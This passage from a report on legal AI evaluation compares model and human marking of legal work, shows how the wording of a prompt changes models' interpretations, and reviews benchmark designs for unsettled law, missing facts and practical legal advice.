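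The Polish exam gave a very different result. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the committee's marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark the three judgments that the committee had failed. Each cell lists the marks for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, in that order:

| Criterion | Maximum | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
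| Legal provisions | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Wording and logic of the ruling | 10 | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o roughly agreed on language but disagreed almost completely on the law. The committee's highest and lowest scores for the judgments were 29 points apart, while GPT-4o's were only 5 points apart. Committee members admitted that the judgments had looked professional at first glance and that they found the faulty reasoning only on closer reading.

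The judges in both studies had a reference answer, so that can't explain the difference. But LEXam's judges had more specific instructions. Two authors with doctoral-level legal training revised the prompt in a pilot until they were satisfied with the marks, and it includes penalties for false citations. In the Polish study, GPT-4o had to mark "legal provisions" out of 30 with no description of what would deserve 5 points or 25.

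GPT-4o's leniency probably explains part of the difference. It was the most lenient of four judges that Fan and colleagues compared, and LEXam limits its influence by counting only the lowest mark from the panel. But leniency alone would have preserved more of the gap between the best judgment and the worst.

Length may also matter. LEXam's reference answers average about 250 words, while Claude's judgment was more than 3,500 words long. A single fundamental error was enough to fail it. Language is a less likely cause, since Fan and colleagues found only minor differences between marking in English and in German, though they did not test Polish.

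The Polish evidence is also much smaller, with three judgments and one judge model. The committee knew that models had written the texts, but its members said the work was so poor that knowing this made no difference.

Model judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected answers that the human raters accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted answers that they rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, the judge put the tested model's accuracy at 62%, while the human raters put it at 72%. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which judges accepted a legal concept that was similar to the right one but incorrect. A benchmark maker therefore can't correct for leniency by deducting a fixed number of points.

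### Automated grading in Germany

Student scripts allow a better test, because their quality varies and human markers have already graded them. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, had 27 models grade 16 scripts from a public-law mock exam and 71 from a criminal-law take-home exam. They gave the models different amounts of guidance. GPT-5 did best, and its weighted kappa with the human grades depended heavily on that guidance:

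| Guidance given to GPT-5 | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Sample solution | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Rubric | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.91 |

In public law, the best figure is 0.91, the same as the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the rubric. But 16 scripts is a very small sample. When Al Zubaer and colleagues simulated a marker who gave random grades, the kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.37, so such a marker would get a kappa above 0.4 about one time in six.

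The result for criminal law is harder to interpret because Al Zubaer and colleagues had no figure for human agreement on those scripts. If two experienced markers would also reach only 0.60, GPT-5 did as well as anyone could expect. The criminal-law scripts averaged about 6,600 words, compared with about 1,500 in public law, and students had months to write them. The instructor wrote the rubric for public law, while another legal expert wrote the one for criminal law.

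Providing the rubric and the solution did not help every model. With both, GPT-5.1, a later version, fell from 0.60 to 0.36 in public law, and several small models stayed close to zero. A benchmark maker therefore has to check each judge model separately, including new versions of models that worked before.

Success in marking student scripts may not carry over to answers written by models, which a benchmark has to mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, compared a model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with blind human reviewers. The judge matched the grades of the expert who had set the case better than 60% of the reviewers did when people had written the solutions, but better than none of them when models had. There were few reviewers, but fluent answers with faulty law also misled GPT-4o in Poland.

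### Rubrics against preferences

*JudgmentBench*, from May 2026, is the most direct comparison of rubrics and preferences on legal work. Its 30 tasks come from Harvey's collection and include drafting counterarguments to a brief and revising an indemnity clause. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers that were meant to be excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as precision and depth.

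Fifty-one lawyers did the marking. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert rubric or chose the better answer in each possible pair. The researchers then checked how well the marks recovered the intended order:

| | Rubric | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 54% | 67% |
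| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation for preferences is high because it pools the choices of many lawyers. A single lawyer's choice matched the intended order only about two times in three. Lawyers made an average of 17 choices for each pair of quality levels in each task. If the choices were independent and each had a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time.

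However, the better answers were usually longer, and the lawyers may have been choosing them for their length. To check, the researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the margin by which the lawyers' preferences beat guessing. Without it, the 67% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54%. Some of the length effect may reflect real quality, since a careful lawyer who covers exceptions writes more.

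The rubrics may also have measured something that barely changed between quality levels. In about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, answers at different levels received the same score. These rubrics mostly reward making specific points, and a model told to write with more nuance may produce a better text that raises the same issues.

Results on real exams are less favourable to pairwise preferences. In a study Nagl describes, GPT-5 marked 205 student scripts from four US law school finals using a condensed version of the professor's rubric. Its marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93. Having it use the rubric to choose between pairs of scripts did not improve the results.

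Preferences only rank answers against each other. A law firm can use them to find out which of two models writes better memos, but not whether either model's memos are good enough to send to a client.

### What unreliable marks do to the comparison of formats

Random marking errors lower the measured correlation between multiple-choice and written scores, as they do in the bar exam. Suppose the two skills have a true correlation of 0.9 and the multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.95. If each taker writes one essay, graded by one marker with a reliability of 0.58, the measured correlation would be 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.58), or about 0.67. Three markers would raise it to 0.79, and 17 to 0.86. A researcher who saw only the 0.67 figure might wrongly conclude that the two formats measure quite different skills.

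Benchmarks can average out much of this noise by scoring each model on many questions. In *LexRubric*, the judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of individual rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59. But when the judge and the experts each ranked six models by total score, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.89. LEXam's open-ended scores average over about 2,500 questions, so random marking errors can't explain much of the disagreement between its two formats, which had a rank correlation of 0.71.

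Averaging doesn't remove a marker's bias. In Poland, the three models averaged about 70 on the knowledge test, counting Claude's unfinished test at its 67% success rate. On the written judgments, they averaged 25 with the committee's marks, 45 points lower, and about 88 with GPT-4o's marks, 17 points higher. The rank correlation between the two parts is 0.5 with the committee's marks and −0.5 with GPT-4o's. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but changing the marker reversed both its sign and which part had the higher average.

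Bias in marking can also make open-ended and multiple-choice tests look more alike than they are. If a judge rewards fluent writing, and stronger models are both more fluent and better at multiple choice, the correlation between the two sets of scores will rise even when the judge misses errors of law.

### Answers that the rubric's author did not expect

A rubric could still be unfair to a good answer even if every marker applied it identically, because whoever writes it decides in advance which points earn marks, much as the writer of a multiple-choice question decides which option is right. But a rubric can be more flexible than an answer key because it can reward a good argument for either side.

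In the public-law case from *GradeLegal*, a city council banned the feeding of pigeons although the ban was not on the meeting's agenda. The city then ordered a resident to stop feeding them, and he sued. A rubric might give four points for discussing whether the missing agenda item makes the ban invalid, and six for discussing whether the order would be lawful under a valid ban. A student who argues convincingly that the ban is invalid may never need to reach the second question. She can then earn only four of the ten points, unless the marker grades her out of four, in which case she can get full marks for a shorter analysis.

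Nagl describes this problem in general terms and concludes that the examiner needs a rule for such cases. He found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on alternative solutions. In *BenGER*, the model judge and the human markers disagreed most on presentation and on results that students had reached by a different route from the reference solution.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the marks that three examiners and 26 LLMs gave the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, using the official marking regulation and a model answer. All 29 markers gave similar marks to the ten answers for which the regulation specified how to mark. The regulation did not cover how to mark the other five, and one examiner disagreed with the other two. On those five, 22 of the LLMs gave marks in or near the range of the two examiners who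 agreed, and no LLM reproduced the third examiner's interpretation.

The three models that the researchers studied more closely agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36 (as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement). But the models agreed because they shared the majority's reading. Researchers who choose a model to mark answers because it agrees with a panel of experts will tend to build that reading into their benchmark, and a model that argues well for the other side may lose marks.

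Nagl recommends that a human examiner read any answer that takes an unforeseen approach. This is practical for a law school exam, where German law already requires the examiner to read every script. For a benchmark with thousands of answers, lawyers would have to read the unusual ones each time someone tested a new model, which would bring back some of the marking costs that multiple choice avoids.

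## Can set answers test the interpretation of legal texts?

In 2024 a US appeals court considered whether a man's insurance for liability arising from "landscaping" applied to his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping, and it answered yes. The court decided the case without ruling on what the word meant, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that language models might help judges find a word's ordinary meaning, or how people without legal training would understand it. US judges often give ordinary meaning great weight.

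Newsom had in effect set a one-question test with no answer key. Researchers have since asked models many such questions, changing only the wording, and compared their answers with people's. LegalBench's interpretation tasks can't show the same thing, because they ask about clauses whose meaning is settled.

### One policy, nine wordings

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one of them, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages his GPS, which was in the car, and the question is whether he is covered. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 native English speakers had judged the same scenarios, with about 30 people answering yes, no or can't decide for each one.

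The researchers tested 15 models on each scenario, using nine wordings of the question. Some asked whether Steve was covered, giving the possible answers as "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether he was not covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was or wasn't. Two offered lettered options, in opposite orders. A model that interprets the policy consistently should reach the same verdict in all nine, even though the same verdict means answering "yes" to some questions and "no" to others.

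In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one of the nine wordings produced the opposite verdict. This is a harsh measure, since a single inconsistent answer counts as a failure, and people also struggle with double negatives such as whether they disagree that someone is not covered. But even when the researchers left out the four most disruptive wordings, the verdict was unanimous only 33% of the time.

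A milder measure is how often a model's verdict differed from its most common verdict for the same scenario. The paper's counts imply a rate of 32% across all the models, compared with about 36% for tossing a coin nine times per scenario. The table shows five of the models, four of which are "tuned", meaning their developers trained them to follow instructions. The last column gives each model's agreement with the majority of people, using the model's best wording.

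| Model | "Covered" verdicts out of 138, plain yes-or-no wording | Verdicts that departed from the model's own majority | Agreement with most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 18% | 83% |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 59 | 29% | 79% |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0 | 23% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 7B, tuned | 53 | 35% | 64% |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 138 | 44% | 38% |

In 84 of the 138 scenarios, most people thought the policyholder was covered, so a model that always answered "covered" would agree with them 61% of the time. A model's answers can also be consistent but uninformative. Llama 8B departed from its most common answer less often than Llama 70B did, but with the plain wording it rejected every claim.

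GPT-4 did much better, and reached the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 scenarios. Its 83% slightly overstates its performance, because the researchers used the human answers to choose how strongly GPT-4 had to favour "yes" before they counted its answer as "covered". It also made some confident mistakes. In one scenario, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". She fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

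Most of these models were small or had little training beyond reading text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument relied on the huge amount of ordinary English that models read in training. They describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 and collected new human judgments. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes of wording, but its answers still did not track people's closely. Newer models may therefore avoid much of the instability but still not interpret policies the way the public does.

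### How a stray word decides the answer

A divorce case shows what instability could mean for the people involved. The Famiglios' prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to the date one of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman gave the clause to an OpenAI model and looked at the probability it assigned to each possible next word. "Second" had 94.72% and "first" had 0.68%. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), repeated the test on a later version of the model, which gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second".

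The later version's preference also depended on how its own sentence began, even though the contract had not changed. In "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second". In "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first".

Multiple choice made things worse in this case, even though a model that picks a letter has no sentence to compose. GPT-3.5 and nearly every version of Claude 3 mostly chose option A, whichever filing it stood for. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less affected by the order of the options but often did not commit to one. The names affected how often this happened. GPT-4 models hedged about 80% of the time when Mark was paying Jennie and 50% of the time when Jennie was paying Mark.

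Grimmelmann and colleagues also repeated Newsom's trampoline questions with GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer. Newsom had first asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". If the model ended its definition with "other features", it was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. The models choose such phrases partly at random.

Their second objection, about construct validity, is that even a perfectly stable model's answers might not reflect what words mean to people. They compare relying on such answers to finding the temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal.

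The models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so the flips are poor evidence about the best models now. They are better evidence about testing methods, because a tester who had asked one model each question once would have seen nothing wrong.

### Why a single score hides the flips

Two models can each score 80% on a test of 100 disputed terms but differ in consistency. Suppose the first always gives the same reading of a term, however the question is worded, while the second has an independent 80% chance of being right each time it answers any question. If each question is asked in nine wordings, the first model answers 80 questions correctly in all nine. The second does so on only about 13, since 0.8⁹ is 0.134.

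Averaging over the wordings would not reveal this, because both averages stay near 80%. The score also stays the same if reversing the options turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. The tester has to report how many questions a model gets right in every wording, or at least how often its verdict changes. With a fixed answer key, this takes only computing time.

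The difference between these models would matter to a lawyer. The second model's advice depends on how the client words the question, and an opponent could try different wordings until it produced the answer he wanted. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) likewise got the contrary answer by making small edits to Newsom's own queries. They recommend using models alongside other tools for investigating legal meaning.

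### The case that models read as people do

Other scholars, who also have data, are more optimistic. Martínez, who re-examined GPT-4's bar exam score, took questions of ordinary meaning from decided US cases and put them to judges, lawyers, laypeople and models. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concludes in *Traditional and Computational Canons* that models predict how people read a text about as well as judges who rely on dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation, but no better.

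This 83% is almost the same as GPT-4's result on the insurance scenarios, but the two sides draw opposite conclusions. Martínez compares the model with a judge, who is also often wrong about how the public reads a text. Purushothama and colleagues compare it with the public itself, and object to a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no dependable warning. Both can be right, because a model might be a reasonable substitute for one judge's intuition but a poor one for a survey.

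Both 83% figures reduce each question to a majority view, which loses information where people are divided. Purushothama and colleagues also compared how strongly each model leaned towards "covered" with the share of people who gave that answer. The closest match was GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no wording, where the model's leaning explained 60% of the variation in that share. Engel and McAdams (2024) argue that a distribution of replies is more useful evidence than the single "best" reply. They tested ChatGPT on Hart's own word, "vehicle", against the answers of more than 2,800 English speakers. Some ways of asking failed, and the one that worked best asked about beliefs and used a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no answer.

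*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares the distributions of models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard used in much of the law. On 19 questions, the models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's by more than chance would explain. Most of these differences were moderate, and only four were extreme. In the most extreme case, a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer exceeded a person's in 94% of pairings. The models also seemed to lean towards governments and companies. Their answers varied less than people's, which a test that recorded only the typical answer would have missed.

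A model's ratings can also follow the same pattern as laypeople's but be too high or too low. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), by Arbel, repeats studies of lay judgment with simulated participants. In one study, people rated a term's legal enforceability highest, consent to it lower, and its fairness lowest. A model could reproduce that order and still rate all three too high. Arbel notes that policymakers would probably rely on the ratings themselves.

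All of these studies use people's opinions as the answer key. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman instead used terms from signed contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it, and asked readers to predict what the hidden term said. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%.

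This is a clever reply to the complaint that legal meaning has no answer key, because the tester knows what the parties wrote even though the text in front of the reader leaves the point open. Arbel and Hoffman also checked whether the models were reading the contract or just guessing what such contracts usually say. Accuracy fell when they withheld the contract, and the predictions changed when they rewrote other terms to favour the opposite side. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one third from the particular wording.

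The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. That is still better than any of the human groups, but a lawsuit is more likely to concern an unusual deal than a normal one. The test also covered only terms that the parties had written down. Arbel and Hoffman argue that unwritten terms are probably just as predictable in many cases. That is harder to accept where the parties left a term out because they couldn't agree on it, and Arbel and Hoffman make an exception for deliberate disagreement.

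### Scoring the scooter when the law is unsettled

Lena's scooter can show how a test might use a disputed question and still have an exact mark. Take the version in the client memo, where the ordinance does not define "vehicle" and the state's highest court has upheld a fine against a moped rider. Suppose that 30 lawyers read the file and 21 of them expect a court to uphold Lena's fine. An ordinary key would mark "lawful" as right and "unlawful" as wrong, although nine competent lawyers chose the second. Other designs treat it differently:

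| Design | What the taker has to do | What earns full marks | Chance of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several accepted answers | Select every argument that a competent lawyer could make, from four | Selecting the two sound arguments and neither of the others | 1 in 16 |
| Spread of expert opinion | Estimate the share of lawyers who expect a court to uphold the fine | 70% | Depends on the distance from 70% |
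| Settled or open | Say whether the text settles the case, once with the definition of "vehicle" and once without | "Settled" with the definition, "open" without it | 1 in 4 |
| Missing fact | Decide whether Lena, who crossed on "a scooter", broke a ban on motor-driven devices, or ask one question | Asking whether the scooter has a motor | Very low |
| Best argument on each side | Choose Lena's best argument from four, and the city's best from another four | Both | 1 in 16 |

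If a question accepts several answers, its options need to include reasons, because nobody could fail a question that accepted both "lawful" and "unlawful". Two sound reasons are that the moped ruling covers anything with a motor, and that a scooter lacks a moped's weight, speed and fumes. An unsound one is that the trial court's decision about the cyclist binds other courts. This format tests whether the test taker can tell a reasonable argument from a bad one on either side. Like a rubric, it gives no credit for a good argument that the question's writer didn't think of.

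When test takers estimate the share of lawyers who would uphold, the marking formula can change who scores better. Suppose 21 of 30 lawyers choose "uphold" and 9 choose "cancel", and one taker estimates the share at 70% and another at 100%. If the tester counts each "uphold" as 1 and each "cancel" as 0, then averages the gaps between the estimate and the 30 verdicts, the second taker does better, with an average gap of 0.30 against 0.42, although the first taker's estimate is exactly right. Squaring each gap before averaging corrects this, and gives 0.21 for the first taker and 0.30 for the second, where lower is better.

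The tester should also ask the model for the share directly, rather than ask it the same question 30 times and count the answers. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite the objection that repeating the question resembles polling one person over and over. It measures how much the model's answers vary, which need not match how much lawyers disagree. The main cost is the lawyers' time. If each of the 30 spends ten minutes on the file at 300 dollars an hour, one question costs 1,500 dollars, though the tester pays it only once. The result also records only what lawyers expect. If Dworkin was right that hard cases can have a best answer, the nine lawyers might have found it.

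A model that called every question open would be right about Lena's case when the definition is left out, so the test also needs the version that includes it. *CALRK-Bench*, the Korean test mentioned earlier, uses a related design. It supplies some statutes and asks what else the test-taker needs, always offering "No additional legal reference" as an option. That option is correct in the 49 questions that supply all the necessary law and wrong in another 230, where some of it is missing.

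Because of those proportions, a model that never judged the supplied law to be enough could still get up to 82% of the 279 questions right. Balanced accuracy or separate scores for the two kinds of question would reveal this failure. The questions come from only 22 consultations, so they provide much less independent evidence than 279 unrelated questions would.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of Canadian law, makes its questions on uncertainty harder by not revealing what they test. Its instructions for writing them require a scenario that lacks a fact the statute depends on, and forbid any hint that something is missing. The question is simply, for example, whether a minister's direction is enforceable against a man named Arthur. An option reading "cannot be determined" would be a hint, so an open answer is the better format here.

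A tester who deletes a fact from a question knows what is missing, so the answer key is reliable. Creating an open question of law is harder. Lawyers could disagree about whether "vehicle" is unclear in Lena's case, so a tester would need a panel of them to confirm that it is.

**The best argument on each side.** *GRACE* also gives the taker a client and a claim to argue, and requires them to answer the strongest counterargument. This is close to what Lena's lawyer does in the memo, but someone has to mark the writing. The set-answer version in the table takes less work to mark, and it would catch a model that could find arguments only for the side it favoured. But picking the city's best reply from a list is much easier than thinking of it.

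### Do models ask for the missing fact?

Clients often leave out facts, so the missing-fact design is probably the closest of the five to ordinary legal work. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, gives the model a conversation with a layperson. If the facts are sufficient, the model predicts whether a court will support, partly support or dismiss each claim. If a legally necessary fact is missing, the model must identify it, explain why it matters and ask a single question about it. The prediction half of the task is a set-answer test because it uses three fixed labels.

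The largest published results come from Singapore. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes SG-LegalClarify, which the data company Scale AI built with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. One example asks what penalty a driver faces for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points, so a model that names a penalty immediately may well be wrong.

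Lawyers who know Singapore law wrote 1,100 questions for the benchmark. They deliberately left out facts that the answer depends on in 760 of them and paired each of these with a complete version, making 1,860 scenarios. The model can question a simulated user before it answers. Three model judges then mark the answer against expert criteria for issue identification, rule recall, application and conclusion. This marking is open-ended, but whether the model asked any questions is as easy to score as a yes-or-no question.

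Without web search, the 19 models tested asked no question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, and asked an unnecessary one in about 28% of the complete scenarios. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on the two kinds of scenario, was about 67%, compared with 50% for a model that always asked. This score overstates their performance, because any question counted as correct when facts were missing. On average, the models asked about only 39% of the facts that the experts considered relevant.

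The answers were also weak. Without web search, the best model met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria and the average was 53.8%. With web search, the best score rose to 77.8% and the average to 63.0%, but the models still met only 56.5% of the criteria for rule recall. Some of the errors on incomplete scenarios therefore did not come from the missing facts.

Sehwag reports that in the web-search trials where a model asked about every missing fact, it reached the correct legal conclusion 55.6% of the time, a wrong one 32.1% of the time and none in the remaining 12.3%. A test that graded only the model's questions would have given all of these trials full marks.

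## Do benchmark scores foretell performance on realistic legal work?

Models have beaten law professors on short answers, such as a ninety-word reply to a student's question. But even the best models seldom produce a document that meets every requirement of a long assignment, such as a report on a whole set of contracts, and a LegalBench score does not predict well which of them will come closest.

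### Short answers from professors and models

The best evidence that models can do without answer options comes from the teaching of contract law. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all teach from the same casebook. Each professor sent in eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, with labels such as "clear answer" or "vague standard". The researchers chose 40 of them, ten of each type:

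| Type | Example | Labelled "clear answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a case or code | Why did a court treat a shop's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first? | 9 of 10 |
| Recall of doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? | 6 of 10 |
| Hypothetical | A offers B a signed poster for 20 dollars, but says B can accept only by sky-writing over the city. B telegraphs an acceptance. Do they have a contract? | 8 of 10 |
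| Policy | If the person making an offer is "master of the offer", why can't he stipulate that silence counts as acceptance? | 1 of 10 |

Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads, in this case the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words, roughly the average length of the professors' own sample answers.

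Finally, the professors compared pairs of anonymous answers to the same question and chose the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between the two AI systems. AI answers won about 75% of their comparisons with professors' answers. Gemini's win rate was lowest on hypotheticals, at 74%, and highest on recall of cases and statutes, at 77%, with policy questions in between.

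All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall. The strongest professor won 51% of comparisons with the AI systems, and the weakest won 3%. Judges flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to 40%.

This is strong evidence against the view that models do well only when a test shows them the options. It is weaker evidence about contested law, because eight of the ten hypotheticals had a clear answer. They mostly required students to apply a settled rule to new facts, as a bar exam question does. The policy questions come closer to the kind of argument that critics say multiple choice leaves out, and the AI answers won about as often on those.

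The professors who judged the answers may have preferred the models' style regardless of content. If every judge picked Gemini's answer three times out of four whatever it said, two judges who saw the same pair would agree about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on recall of cases and 65% on hypotheticals. They therefore seem to share a standard for a good policy answer, but on hypotheticals they agreed hardly more often than a preference for style would produce.

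Style explains part of the preference. Longer answers won more often, and the researchers could partly predict the winner from features such as length, structure and readability. But the AI answers won more often than those features predicted, especially when they favoured the professor's answer.

A 90-word answer leaves much of a lawyer's work untested. The student has already found the issue, and the sky-writing question contains every relevant fact. Nobody has to search for authorities, question a client or answer an opponent. The experts wrote their answers in a hurry, and a professor with an hour and a library would have written better ones. Choosing between two answers also doesn't show that either is good enough. In Stanford Report's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the work, says that how to use such tools to help students learn is still an open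 question.

The professors who took part may not be typical either. The researchers invited 60 and 16 agreed, with the highest-ranked law schools over-represented.

Human judges evaluated only two systems, which is too few to compare with the systems' set-answer scores. Salinas and colleagues therefore had a model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge nine more, after checking that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. All the systems beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first.

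Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed both its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5, although GPT-5 scores 1.7 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard. Google had tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro for teaching, and Salinas and colleagues suspect that Google later stopped doing this. If they are right, a developer can make a model better or worse at explaining law without a matching change in its score on a test with set answers.

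### Advice for people with a legal problem

Clients rarely ask questions as tidy as those on a law exam. *LexRubric*, the Chinese benchmark with the car-lien question, can be used to measure the difference. Its 473 consultation tasks come from messages real users sent, and legal experts wrote its 176 exam-style questions. Both kinds require written answers, which the same model judge marks against rubrics.

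Kimi K2.6, which has the highest overall score at 75.2%, scored 81.6% on the exam questions and 72.8% on the consultations. Most of the other strong models also did worse on the consultations. Both tasks use the same answer format, so that can't explain the gap. According to *LexRubric*, consultations are harder because the model must work out what the user wants, organise the facts and give advice the user can act on. The rubrics may also contribute, since they average 22 items for a consultation and 10 for an exam question.

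The rank correlation between scores on the exam questions and the consultations is 0.90 across all 18 models, but it falls to 0.78 without four much weaker models that score below 25% on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fifth on consultations and eleventh on exam questions. Exam scores are therefore an imperfect guide to performance on practical advice, even when the exam requires written answers rather than multiple-choice ones.

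*PLawBench* has 850 tasks in consultation, case analysis and drafting, mostly from real Chinese cases. The clients in it ramble, leave out facts that hurt them and use legal words wrongly. Some say they were "defrauded" when the facts don't meet the legal definition of fraud. GPT-5.2 has the best score, 69.7%, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Four of the 24 models also appear, in the same or nearly the same version, on Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard:

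| Model | LegalBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 35.8% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but the gaps between them are very different. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by less than 4 points on LegalBench and by 32 on PLawBench. Some of the larger gap may come from knowledge of Chinese law, which LegalBench doesn't test. Still, a buyer who saw only the LegalBench scores would think GPT-4o was nearly as good as GPT-5.

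The drafting tasks also reveal a fault that multiple-choice questions could easily miss. Models often wrote the lawsuit the client asked for even when the client had no right to sue or had chosen the wrong court. A careful lawyer would have told the client about the problem before drafting. *PLawBench* calls this behavior "blind compliance" and attributes to it the models' lower marks on documents for plaintiffs than on documents for defendants.

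Practice-based tests can disagree with one another as much as with set-answer tests. PLawBench and LexRubric both cover Chinese law and use expert rubrics, but GPT-5.2 ranked first of 24 models on PLawBench and fourteenth of 18 on LexRubric. Qwen3-Max scored 5 points below GPT-5.2 on PLawBench but 18 points above it on LexRubric, so no set-answer score could have predicted both results. The choice of judge model probably does not explain GPT-5.2's low rank on LexRubric, because three other judge models produced almost the same ranking.

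The closest English counterpart is the legal part of PRBench, a set of 500 practice-based questions with expert rubrics. *PLawBench* argues that PRBench's general scoring framework doesn't suit legal reasoning.

Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first contact for Americans with civil legal problems. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, published by EconoTimes in November 2026, describes a test of 252 scenarios under the law of six states, written with the help of legal-aid experts. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the tested models could ask questions and search the web. An automated judge compared each exchange with an expert rubric.

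The models met between 78% and 87% of the criteria for explaining the law. They met only 30% to 50% of the criteria when the user needed a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office or a court's self-help centre. Most instead referred the user to a national directory, which left her to work out which listed programme covers her area.

Models did well at explaining legal concepts, which takes the kind of knowledge that bar questions test. They did less well at referrals. A useful referral depends on knowing which office serves a particular county and takes a particular kind of case, and bar exams don't ask about that. Qwen 3.8 Max had the best overall score, 76.4%, but the top three were within the margin of error. None of the 23 models reached 80%, the threshold Vals AI set for a dependable first contact.

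The test also covers only the conversation. Even a perfect referral may not get someone a lawyer, since legal-aid organisations in a 2022 study had to turn away 49% of requests.

### Assignments for a law firm

Lawyers also give each other work that takes hours, such as legal research. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes a test in which ChatGPT, three legal AI products and a control group of lawyers answered 200 legal research questions of the kind that arise in private practice. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers.

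Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses stricter marking, passing an answer only if it meets every requirement. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, half a point ahead of the next two models.

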